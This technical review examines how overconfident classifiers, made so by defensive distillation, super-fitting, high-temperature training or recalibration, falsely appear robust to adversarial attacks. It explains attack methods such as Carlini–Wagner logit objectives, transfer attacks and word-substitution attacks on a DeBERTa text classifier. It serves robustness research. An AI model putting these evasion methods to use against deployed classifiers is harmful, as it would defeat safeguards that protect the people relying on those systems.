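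The researchers took 100 test pictures from each data set and tried to make the network misclassify each picture as each of the nine wrong classes, which made 900 attempts per network. At temperature 20, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89 to 1.34 per cent on MNIST and from 89.9 to 16.76 per cent on CIFAR-10. At temperature 100, the rates were 0.45 per cent on MNIST and 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature tested, and at temperature 20 it was slightly higher on CIFAR-10 than without distillation.

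Papernot and colleagues also measured the average size of the gradient's entries for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The average was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 pictures without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at temperature 100. They took this as a sign that the model had become smoother around those pictures. But they ran their computations in 32-bit numbers, which start to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸. For nearly four-fifths of the pictures, the gradient was either zero or close to the smallest positive number that this format could store.

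Another of their measurements has a similar problem. They estimated robustness as the average share of brightness values that an attacker has to change, and reported a rise from 1.55 to 14.08 per cent on MNIST. But their searches could change at most 112 values, which is 14.3 per cent of an MNIST picture. The average is so close to this limit that nearly all the searches must have ended at or just below it. The 14.08 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects the limit and gives little information about the decision boundary.

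One of their control experiments also fits the saturation explanation better than they realised. They trained the MNIST network on labels that gave 0.9 to the true class and split the rest equally among the other classes, and JSMA still succeeded 86 per cent of the time. They attributed the difference from distillation to the missing information about which classes resemble each other. But a network trained towards a confidence of 0.9 has no reason to develop very large logits, at least at temperature 1, so its softmax wouldn't saturate.

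Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks, including FGSM, might still succeed. They were more confident about an attacker who knew of the defence, writing that "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

### The first adapted attack

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added their results for FGSM, which also failed on distilled digit classifiers. That month, Carlini and Wagner published a short paper that adapted JSMA to the defence. They had learned from the defence's designers that the JSMA used on distilled networks differentiated the softmax output, whereas the original differentiated the logits. The softmax version fails on distilled networks because the softmax saturates, and the logit version fails because it gives too much weight to very unlikely classes.

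Carlini and Wagner kept the softmax but divided the logits by T first. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. On a digit classifier distilled at temperature 100, the new attack reached its target for 96.4 per cent of the pictures, changing 36.4 pixels on average, or less than 5 per cent of the picture. On an ordinary network it succeeded for 86 per cent, changing 45 pixels on average. They point out that they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, so the higher success rate doesn't mean that distillation made the network weaker.

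Defensive distillation did stop JSMA, which is a targeted attack, so Katzir and Elovici went too far when they later called it "inherently incapable" of stopping targeted attacks. JSMA failed because it used the derivative of the target class's probability, which contains that probability as a factor and so approaches zero when the probability does. A targeted attack on the cross-entropy loss keeps its gradient because the logarithm in the loss cancels that factor.

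### An objective built on logits

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner replaced the softmax altogether. Their attacker looks for a picture x′ that is close to the original x and that the network assigns to a chosen target class $t$, by solving

$$\text{minimise } \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa \Big)$$

The first term is the squared Euclidean length of the change. The function $f$ is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than the target. With κ set to 0, $f$ drops to zero once the target catches up, which leaves only the size of the change to minimise. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. The attacker tries different values of $c$ to find the smallest that still produces an adversarial example. To keep every brightness value between 0 and 1, the attacker writes each one as (tanh w + 1)/2 and searches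 over w, which can take any value.

Saturation has no effect on $f$ because $f$ contains no probabilities. For the distilled cat picture with logits of 400, 200 and 100, and with "dog" as the target, $f$ is 400 − 200 = 200, and its gradient is the slope of the cat logit minus the slope of the dog logit. If the logits are 100 times larger, so are $f$ and its gradient, and the attacker compensates by making $c$ 100 times smaller.

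The choice of objective matters on ordinary networks too. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on an undistilled MNIST classifier. Two of them used the gap between the highest-scoring other class and the target class, one in probabilities and the other in logits. With random targets and the same optimiser, the attack found an adversarial example in 44 per cent of cases using probabilities and in every case using logits.

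They built two further attacks for other measures of distance. To change as few pixels as possible, they ran the Euclidean attack repeatedly, each time locking the pixel whose change contributed least at its original value. To keep the largest single change small, they penalised only changes above a threshold, which they gradually lowered.

### How far away were the adversarial examples?

Carlini and Wagner then distilled networks at temperature 100, using the original architectures for both data sets. The older attacks failed on these networks, and all three new attacks succeeded every time. The average sizes of the changes, for randomly chosen target classes and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

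| Data set | Measure of the change | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST | Euclidean length | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | Largest single change | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest single change | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the Euclidean length of the attack's changes to the image grew by about 80 per cent, and the largest change to any pixel value grew by nearly as much. The changes were still tiny, with the largest rising from about 3 to about 6 brightness levels out of 255, within the usual limit of 8. The increase also doesn't prove that the decision boundary moved, because the attack may have searched a little less well on the distilled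 network.

Carlini and Wagner also tested whether temperature had any effect, by distilling MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The success rate of JSMA fell quickly as the temperature rose, just as in the original experiments. But the average distance to the adversarial examples found by the Euclidean attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). If high temperatures smoothed the network, this distance should have increased. This is the clearest evidence against the smoothing explanation, though they give it only for MNIST, and it doesn't explain the larger distances on CIFAR-10.

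They wrote that they could not explain why FGSM kept failing on distilled networks even when they divided the logits by T, which should have restored the gradient. Softmax saturation therefore can't be the whole reason. But FGSM takes only one step, and even on their ordinary MNIST network it reached a random target in just 42 per cent of cases, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness, especially when an iterative attack succeeds on every image.

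### Adversarial examples from another network

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence a second time without using the distilled network's gradient. They made adversarial examples on an undefended network and tried them on the distilled one. The distilled network may still correctly classify an example that only just crosses the undefended network's boundary, so they looked for examples that the undefended network misclassified with high confidence. The constant κ sets how high that confidence must be. With κ = 20, the optimiser continues until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by 20.

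They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ and was close to 100 per cent at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100 per cent, but only at κ = 40.

The test shows that the adversarial examples exist regardless of the distilled network's gradient, because the attacker never computes it. The test is less informative about how far the pictures are from the network's decision boundary. Distilled networks needed κ = 40, and a higher κ generally requires a larger change to the picture. Their boundary may therefore have been somewhat further away, or it may only have differed more from the first network's boundary. Carlini and Wagner recommended the test for any new defence, including those that block gradients completely.

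### The extended version

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, conceded that attackers could now evade the original method by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended substitute network or by using optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They attributed the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking, saying that distillation had destroyed the gradients FGSM and JSMA rely on "instead of reducing the model's error".

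Their new version still trains two networks in turn, but keeps both at temperature 1 throughout. This removes the step that had inflated the logits. It also stops using the first network's probabilities as labels. Instead, the second network learns how uncertain the first one was about each training picture. To measure this, the defender runs the first network about 20 times on the same picture, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and calculates how much the logits vary. If σ(x) is this variation for picture x and σ_max is the highest value in the training set, the second network's labels are

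$$k_{\text{true}} = 1 - \alpha \, \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha \, \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

The outlier class is an extra class for suspicious inputs, and all the remaining classes get 0. Papernot and McDaniel set α to 0.9, so a picture with half the maximum variation gets 0.55 for its true class and 0.45 for the outlier class. To deal with very small perturbations, they also added a training loss term based on the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit. The second network is trained to be less confident on uncertain pictures, which is nearly the opposite of the original method.

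Papernot and McDaniel tested the new version on MNIST only. Its accuracy was 97.28 per cent, compared with 98.41 per cent for an undefended network, and it marked fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary pictures as outliers. Three attacks fooled the undefended network on 90.8 to 96.0 per cent of the pictures. The defended network handled a large share of the pictures from two of them, JSMA and a relative of FGSM, when the Euclidean length of the change was below 4. The third attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's objective, still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5. Adversarial examples transferred from other networks fooled the defended network about as often as direct attacks did, which Papernot and McDaniel took as a sign that it was not masking its gradients.

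These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the defence now also counts as successful when it marks an altered picture as an outlier without recovering its class. Papernot and McDaniel described the evaluation as preliminary.

### Which part of the original claim survived?

The attack results of 2015 hold up for the attacks that Papernot and colleagues used. Carlini and Wagner found the same fall in JSMA's success, and so did *TEAM* (2020), which repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In those tests, distillation was very effective against JSMA, FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. It made only a marginal difference to new attacks whose objectives did not use the gradient of the softmax. The claim about accuracy also held up. Carlini and Wagner's distilled MNIST network classified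 99.1 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, against 99.4 per cent for their ordinary one.

Later attacks refuted the claim that distilled networks are robust. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, lists three kinds of successful attack: a JSMA variant with the logits divided by T, Carlini and Wagner's attacks, and attacks through a substitute network. The only sign of a real gain is the greater distance on CIFAR-10. That gain is far smaller than the original success rates suggested, and it might disappear under a better search.

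## How robust do image classifiers trained directly for confidence appear?

Defensive distillation saturated the softmax as a side effect of changing the temperature. Later researchers saturated it in other ways, such as training for a very long time, using a loss that rewards large logit margins, training at a high temperature, or altering the training images. In the best cases, these classifiers lose less than one percentage point of accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss, whereas adversarially trained networks lose tens of points. Attacks that work through the logits have greatly reduced the accuracy, often to zero, but researchers haven't tried them on all of these classifiers.

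### Training far beyond a perfect fit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting*, trained two networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures with the ordinary cross-entropy loss for up to 30,000 epochs (passes through the training set), far longer than usual. One was a small network with three convolutional layers and the other was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design, which took a few days to train. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures ended somewhat below its usual level. But accuracy under twenty steps of PGD, normally close to zero for an undefended network, rose to 83.45 per cent for the small network and 69.72 per cent for ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues called this state super-fitting.

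They attribute it to saturation. Averaged over the pictures of each class, the true class's logit was far above the others, most of which were well below zero, and they show that the gradient vanishes as the wrong logits fall towards minus infinity. This explanation is right except that the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a large margin makes the gradient vanish whatever the sign of the wrong logits.

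As accuracy under attack rose, so did the average loss on the attacked pictures. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the loss to become very small. Large logits explain both trends. A misclassified picture with a margin of −200 has a loss of about 200. If one picture in ten is like this, the average loss is about 20, even if the loss on every other picture is exactly zero.

To avoid days of training, they devised a shortcut called MUCS, for "minimize unrelated category scores". It adds a second loss, the largest wrong logit minus the true one:

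$$L_{\text{MUCS}} = \max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y$$

This is the logit margin with its sign reversed. Cross-entropy rewards a larger margin less and less as the margin grows, whereas the MUCS loss falls by 1 per unit at any margin and has no minimum. Once the average margin on the training pictures is positive, the network can keep lowering this loss by multiplying all its logits by a larger number, which leaves the decision boundary where it was. (*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses the same freedom on purpose, to mislead attackers who see only a model's scores.)

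| Network | Loss | Training iterations | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Cross-entropy | 30,000 | 88.97 | 83.45 |
| Small network | MUCS | 500 | 86.86 | 85.83 |
| ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 30,000 | 84.10 | 69.72 |
| ResNet-18 | MUCS | 3,000 | 82.65 | 84.21 |

MUCS was much faster but cost some accuracy on unaltered pictures, so Yang and colleagues combined it with cross-entropy in their later experiments.

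In the last row, the attack achieved practically nothing, and accuracy was higher with it than without it. The best possible attack can't raise accuracy on the same pictures, because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. PGD's random starting noise may have corrected some of the network's mistakes, or the two figures may come from different samples of pictures.

### What the attacks on super-fitted networks measured

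Yang and colleagues compared super-fitting with defensive distillation at temperature 100. They used FGSM and BIM, an iterative attack like PGD but without the random start. The super-fitted small network classified 89.05 per cent of the pictures correctly whether they were unaltered, attacked with FGSM or attacked with twenty steps of BIM. For ResNet-18, all three figures were 83.87 per cent. The distilled small network dropped from 86.79 to 82.31 per cent under FGSM.

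They concluded that super-fitting defends completely against such weak attacks. But both attacks start from the unaltered picture and leave it unchanged when the gradient is zero, so the experiment may have measured accuracy on the unaltered pictures three times. A network with a working gradient would almost certainly have misclassified at least a few more pictures under attack.

For their main comparison, Yang and colleagues ran three stronger attacks on 1,280 random test images. The first two were 100 steps of PGD and 100 steps of APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. The third was Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), which chooses its starting points more carefully.

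| Test set | Unaltered (%) | PGD (%) | APGD (%) | A³ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.32 | 86.56 | 84.33 | 78.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.21 | 55.19 | 52.32 | 41.71 |

These scores are for the small super-fitted network. Yang and colleagues compared them with the scores of about 50 published defences, many using far larger networks, and reported that their own defence was the most robust. On CIFAR-10, for example, a large network trained with TRADES scored 63.25 per cent under PGD and 57.57 per cent under A³.

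A³ reduced accuracy the most, probably because its first several steps move the image even where the cross-entropy gradient is zero. This works because they follow the gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the logits, which contains no probabilities. Although these steps don't aim at any particular wrong class, A³ fooled the CIFAR-10 network on about 70 more images than APGD did.

After these first steps, the original A³ follows a margin loss, which also uses the logits directly. Yang and colleagues replaced that loss with cross-entropy, although they still call the attack the default version. The change seems to have weakened the attack badly. Feature Scatter, a rival defence, scored 62.29 per cent under their PGD but 72.34 per cent under their A³, even though A³ is the more elaborate attack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), which introduced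 A³, reports that adding its starting step to an ordinary iterative attack cut Feature Scatter's score from 55.00 to 38.24 per cent. The neural-level-sets defence came second in the A³ comparison with 76.71 per cent, but Croce and Hein had already reduced it to about 40 per cent by attacking its logits.

Yang and colleagues claim only that super-fitting resists white-box attacks based on cross-entropy, including future ones. They name AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack as examples that use other losses. Even this claim is too broad, because their derivation covers only the loss of the true class at temperature 1. Targeted FGSM and Yu and Xu's MIFPE both use cross-entropy but keep a usable gradient on saturated networks.

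No published attack on a super-fitted network seems to use a loss computed from the network's logits, so the accuracy of these networks under a suitable attack is unknown. The method gives little reason to expect high accuracy, because larger logits lower both of its losses whether or not the decision boundary moves away from the images.

### Saturation without a defence

Ordinary training can also saturate a network if the task is easy enough. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. The researchers trained one ResNet-20 on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, and tested it on 500 of each. The gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero for all 1,000 images, and the network's average confidence rounded to 1.0.

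In one worked example, a ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6. In 32-bit arithmetic, this margin of 97.8 is large enough to cause complete underflow only on hardware that treats the smallest numbers as zero.

To see how much the missing gradients mattered, the researchers ran APGD with cross-entropy and then with the plain difference between the two logits. They did this for the network trained on clear bubbles and for a second ResNet-20, whose training pictures also included marginal marks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at increasing budgets:

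| Training pictures | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and marginal marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Clear and marginal marks | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |

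Two of the cross-entropy results are absurd. The network trained on marginal marks appears to become more robust as the attacker's budget grows, even though a larger budget allows every change a smaller one does. The network trained on clear bubbles appears perfectly robust even when the attacker can repaint the entire image.

Using the logit difference removes both absurd results, but the second network still scores 100 per cent with a budget of 8. Filled and empty bubbles look very different, so the missing gradient may not have hidden any weakness at small budgets. When the gradient is zero, a good score is worthless as evidence of robustness, but the network may still be robust.

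The researchers believe they were the first to see zero gradients in classifiers without a defence. Yang and colleagues' first networks, trained only with cross-entropy, are arguably an earlier case.

### Training at a high temperature

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and tested them all at temperature 1. This is defensive distillation without the second network, and Katzir and Elovici tried much the same method in 2019. Xuan and colleagues present the resulting robustness as new and don't cite the original defence.

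They trained a ResNet50 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, that had already learned from a much larger set of pictures. They attacked both with twenty steps of PGD and with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, at a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies in per cent included:

| Training temperature | ResNet50, unaltered | ResNet50, PGD | ResNet50, Carlini–Wagner | Transformer, unaltered | Transformer, PGD | Transformer, Carlini–Wagner |
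|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05 | 0 | 27.79 | 98.45 | 0 | 26.13 |
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 | 98.29 | 0 | 31.69 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 | 98.06 | 89.07 | 31.89 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 | 98.23 | 97.10 | 38.21 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 | 98.07 | 97.87 | 38.26 |

Xuan and colleagues write that because they attacked at temperature 1, the "attack gradients are not attenuated" and reflect the model's true sensitivity. Dividing the logits by T does also divide the gradient by T, but this would hardly have affected PGD, which ignores the gradient's size. The real problem, which defensive distillation already had, is that the enlarged logits saturate the softmax at temperature 1. An attack at the training temperature would have avoided this. Later in the paper, Xuan and colleagues themselves say that high-temperature networks have weak gradients, and they count this among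 the reasons for the robustness.

The PGD scores also look like the result of a numerical threshold. Between temperatures 10 and 30, ResNet50's accuracy under PGD jumps from 0.56 to 91.09 per cent, while its accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack rises by less than four points. The 32-bit gradient vanishes once the margin passes a point somewhere between 87 and 103. If a typical margin is 8 at temperature 1 and grows in proportion to the temperature, it would be below that point at temperature 10, at 80, and above it at temperature 30, at 240. The transformer's accuracy under PGD jumps between temperatures 1 and 10, from 0 to 89.07 per cent, while its accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack rises only from 31.69 to 31.89 per cent.

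Carlini and Wagner's attack gives the more credible scores here, but they are still too high. It gives the ordinary ResNet50 a score of 19.19 per cent, although PGD fools that network on every picture and its true robust accuracy is therefore zero. The Carlini–Wagner score also varies between 16 and 28 per cent among the networks trained at temperatures 0.1, 0.5 and 1, though PGD reduces them all to zero. The 37.32 per cent at temperature 100 is therefore a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and much of the apparent gain of 18 points may come from differences in how well the attack's search worked. Xuan and colleagues say they based both attacks on cross-entropy. If so, their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack lacked the logit objective that made the original effective against distillation.

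### Does it count if the attacker picks a class?

Xuan and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class, called a prototype, and the class's logit measures how well the picture's features match it. After training at a high temperature, a picture's features were almost equally far from all the wrong prototypes. The variance of these distances across the CIFAR-10 test pictures fell as the temperature rose, except at the most extreme temperatures. Because no wrong class is much closer than the others, the cross-entropy gradient pushes the picture towards all of them at once, and they argue that this makes a good attack direction very hard to find.

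This may well be true of the gradient, but adversarial examples could still exist. An attacker can choose one wrong class and push the image towards that class alone. Xuan and colleagues accept that their networks don't resist targeted attacks, though they give no figures.

Xuan and colleagues also exclude two attacks that count any wrong answer as a success. One uses the DLR loss from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This loss is the logit margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. The other, FAB, looks for the nearest decision boundary. They argue that both attacks select a target class themselves and so aren't really untargeted. But the definition of an adversarial example doesn't depend on how the attacker found it. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can try whichever class is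 easiest to reach, so a robust network has to withstand that too.

Some of the benefits of a high temperature are real. On CIFAR-100, training at temperature 10 instead of 1 raised ResNet50's accuracy from 74.58 to 78.21 per cent on unaltered pictures, and from 46.47 to 50.67 per cent on pictures with common kinds of damage, such as noise and blur. These tests involve no attack, so missing gradients can't have inflated the scores. Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that a low temperature concentrates each training update on the most easily confused classes, while a high one spreads it more evenly.

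They also tried the temperature in adversarial training, using the loss

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(z(x)/T,\; y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(z(x_{\text{adv}}),\; y\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked version of the picture $x$, and the temperature applies only to the unaltered picture. At temperatures of 1, 10 and 70, a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 had accuracies of 42.63, 40.95 and 49.16 per cent under PGD, and 85.67, 81.71 and 84.28 per cent on unaltered pictures.

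This gain is harder to dismiss than the others. The attacked pictures go into the loss at temperature 1, where a misclassified picture with large logits greatly increases the loss, so the network can't inflate its logits freely. The score is also far below the accuracy on unaltered pictures. But Xuan and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, tested these networks only with PGD. Yu and Xu lowered the hypersphere-embedding network's score by 7.6 points just by rescaling its logits, more than the 6.5 points gained here.

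### Changing the training pictures

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) unintentionally produced overconfident networks. They wanted to alter a set of training pictures so that any network trained on it in the ordinary way would be robust. Researchers would then need to do the demanding work only once, when creating the pictures.

For this they needed to know how changing a training picture would affect the finished classifier. Retraining a network after each change would take far too long, so they used a formula for the predictions of an infinitely wide network after training:

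$$\hat f(x) = K(x, X)^{\top} K(X, X)^{-1}\, Y$$

$X$ is the set of training pictures and $Y$ their labels. The kernel $K$ measures how similar two pictures are from the point of view of such a network. Tsilivis and colleagues could differentiate this formula with respect to every pixel in $X$. Their method, adv-KIP, works as follows:

1. Draw a set $X$ of up to 40,000 pictures from the original training data.
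2. Draw a second set of pictures and attack them with PGD, using the cross-entropy gradient of the formula's predictions.
3. Adjust the pixels of $X$, and optionally the labels $Y$, so that the formula classifies the attacked pictures better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few hundred rounds.

The finished pictures look much like the originals. Tsilivis and colleagues trained several networks on them and compared these with adversarially trained networks of the same design. They tested them with PGD and then with AutoAttack, at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST. The accuracies in per cent were:

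| Data set and network | Optimised data, unaltered | Optimised data, PGD | Optimised data, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, PGD | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 98.15 | 97.17 | 0.00 | 95.82 | 88.77 |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 72.10 | 67.03 | 0.00 | 31.49 | 26.18 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 68.87 | 49.06 | 0.89 | 24.41 | 18.95 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 74.88 | 53.18 | 0.27 | 24.88 | 24.09 |
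| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 81.53 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 39.17 | 35.35 |

Under PGD alone, training on the optimised data gives higher accuracy than adversarial training for every network except ResNet20, often by a factor of two. Under AutoAttack, accuracy falls almost to zero. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, the simple CIFAR-10 network withstood only APGD with cross-entropy, under which it kept 66.33 per cent accuracy. It kept no more than 0.03 per cent under any of the other three, two of which are targeted and one of which is a random search that uses no gradient. Since the random search succeeds on practically every picture, adversarial examples must be easy to find. Halving the budget to 4/255 raised the network's accuracy under AutoAttack only to 0.02 per cent.

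Tsilivis and colleagues traced the failure to overconfidence. They tracked the loss and the size of the gradient during training, separately for the test pictures that the simple network classified correctly and those it misclassified. Both shrank towards zero for the correctly classified pictures but grew for the misclassified ones, which would explain the rising average loss in Yang and colleagues' networks. The network was extremely confident about nearly every picture. In an adversarially trained network, by contrast, the loss fell on both groups and the confidence was lower than the accuracy.

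The timing also points to saturation. Accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had already reached zero. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because their formula describes a network at the end of its training. But saturation would also set in at this stage, since further training then mainly raises the network's confidence.

Their procedure also favoured saturation. In step 3, pictures that flatten the gradient reduce the loss just as well as pictures that move the decision boundary, because PGD fails in both cases. Tsilivis and colleagues confirmed that the gradients shrank during this process. When they later trained networks on the finished pictures, they chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy under PGD, which favours the most saturated network. They have no firm explanation for why ResNet20, unlike the other networks,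 scored close to zero even under PGD.

The same weakness appeared in a well-known earlier data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) used an adversarially trained network to construct pictures meant to contain only robust features, which are patterns that a small perturbation can't reverse. The method started from an unrelated picture and changed it until the network's internal representation of it matched that of a given training picture. Networks trained normally on these pictures resisted PGD.

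Tsilivis and colleagues recreated these pictures and got the same result under PGD, with 52.91 per cent accuracy for the simple network and 34.64 per cent for VGG11. AutoAttack reduced these accuracies to 0.00 and 0.40 per cent. Making the pictures from a genuinely robust network therefore wasn't enough to transfer its robustness to networks trained on them. This removes one of the experiments that supported Ilyas and colleagues' wider theory that classifiers rely on useful but fragile patterns, though it doesn't refute the theory.

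### A defence from 2026 with the same pattern

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes ConjMask, a method that fine-tunes a network already trained to classify CIFAR-10. When the network misclassifies a training picture or classifies it with very low confidence, the method finds the pixels with the largest product of brightness and gradient. It blends random values into those pixels and trains the network on the result. This is meant to make the network depend less on the pixels that contribute most to the match between the picture and its gradient, which Zhang and colleagues link to vulnerability.

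They tested ConjMask with PGD and with APGD using two different losses, at a budget of 8/255. For ResNet-18, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| ConjMask | 85.27 | 77.55 | 77.02 | 1.28 |
| ConjMask with logit penalty | 87.64 | 62.71 | 36.92 | 43.29 |
| TRADES | 74.57 | 44.14 | 43.92 | 42.27 |

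With ConjMask alone, changing the attack's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowers accuracy from 77.02 to 1.28 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report this, call the robustness "objective-dependent", and present ConjMask as a test of their theory rather than a complete defence. They also say that the finished network contains no mechanism for obscuring gradients. That is true of its architecture, but it is also true of super-fitted networks. Saturation probably caused the ConjMask result, but this has not been proven.

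The results with the logit penalty partly support this reading. The penalty grows with the variance of the logits, so it discourages large margins. Accuracy under cross-entropy APGD fell by 40 points, as expected if the penalty restored a missing gradient. But accuracy under DLR rose from 1.28 to 43.29 per cent, which saturation can't explain, because the DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The network may have gained some real robustness, or its adversarial examples may have become harder to find for another reason.

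The confidence-trained network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.92 per cent, lower than any of the TRADES network's three scores. It may be lower still, because PGD and APGD with the same loss differ by 26 points on this network, which suggests that neither attack found all the adversarial examples within the allowed perturbation. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the full AutoAttack.

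## What happened when overconfident text classifiers were recalibrated?

Most researchers who made image classifiers overconfident retrained them, which may also have moved the decision boundary. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by changing only the confidence of a trained text classifier. The classifier's accuracy under a standard attack rose from 20.42 to 59.29 per cent, but fell back to 20.45 per cent when the attacker corrected the temperature. They also found that a recent form of adversarial training produced the same false gain by accident.

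### How an attack on text searches

A text classifier assigns a text a class, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An attacker replaces words with synonyms or misspells them, within limits meant to preserve the meaning, until the classifier returns a wrong class. They can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel. A sentence of 20 words with ten possible replacements for each word has about 7 × 10²⁰ variants, so the attacker needs to know which words to change first.

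Probability Weighted Word Saliency, or PWWS, gets this information from the classifier's probabilities. *TSCheater* (2024), which applies the same scoring to Tibetan, sets out the steps. The attacker first blanks out each word in turn and records how much the probability of the true class falls:

$$S_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid \hat{x}_i)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $y$ is its true class and $\hat{x}_i$ is the text with word $i$ blanked out. The attacker then finds the best substitute for each word and records how much it lowers the same probability, $\Delta P_i^*$. The two numbers give the word's score:

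$$H_i = \mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

The attacker replaces words in descending order of score until the predicted class changes. None of this requires a gradient. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) points out that TextFooler and BAE, two other word-replacement attacks, also rank words by the drop in confidence. Even attackers who have the weights may choose words this way, as in the white-box attack in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020).

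Saturation removes the differences that the ranking depends on. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a film review as negative with a logit margin of 3. Blanking out "dull" lowers the margin to 1, and blanking out "film" lowers it to 2.9. In 32-bit arithmetic, the classifier gives these probabilities of "negative":

| Text | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.953 | 1 |
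| Without "film" | 0.948 | 1 |
| Without "dull" | 0.731 | 1 |

At temperature 1, the drop for "dull" is more than 40 times the drop for "film", so the attacker starts with "dull". At temperature 0.05, the three margins become 60, 58 and 20. The probability rounds to exactly 1 for margins above 16.6, so both drops are zero. The attacker then can't tell which word to change first, and often can't tell which synonym to choose.

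### The same network at a lower temperature

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews in the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. They then divided the trained model's logits by a temperature far below 1, which raised its average confidence from 97.08 to 99.98 per cent. This did not change any predicted class, so accuracy on unaltered texts remained 88.96 per cent, and every adversarial example for the original model still worked on the overconfident one.

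They attacked both versions with BAE, TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. Robust accuracy in per cent was:

| Temperature of the classifier | What the attacker does | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Attacks directly | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Very low | Attacks directly | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
| Very low | Calibrates first | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
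| Very low | Searches for the best temperature first | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.90 | 21.06 |

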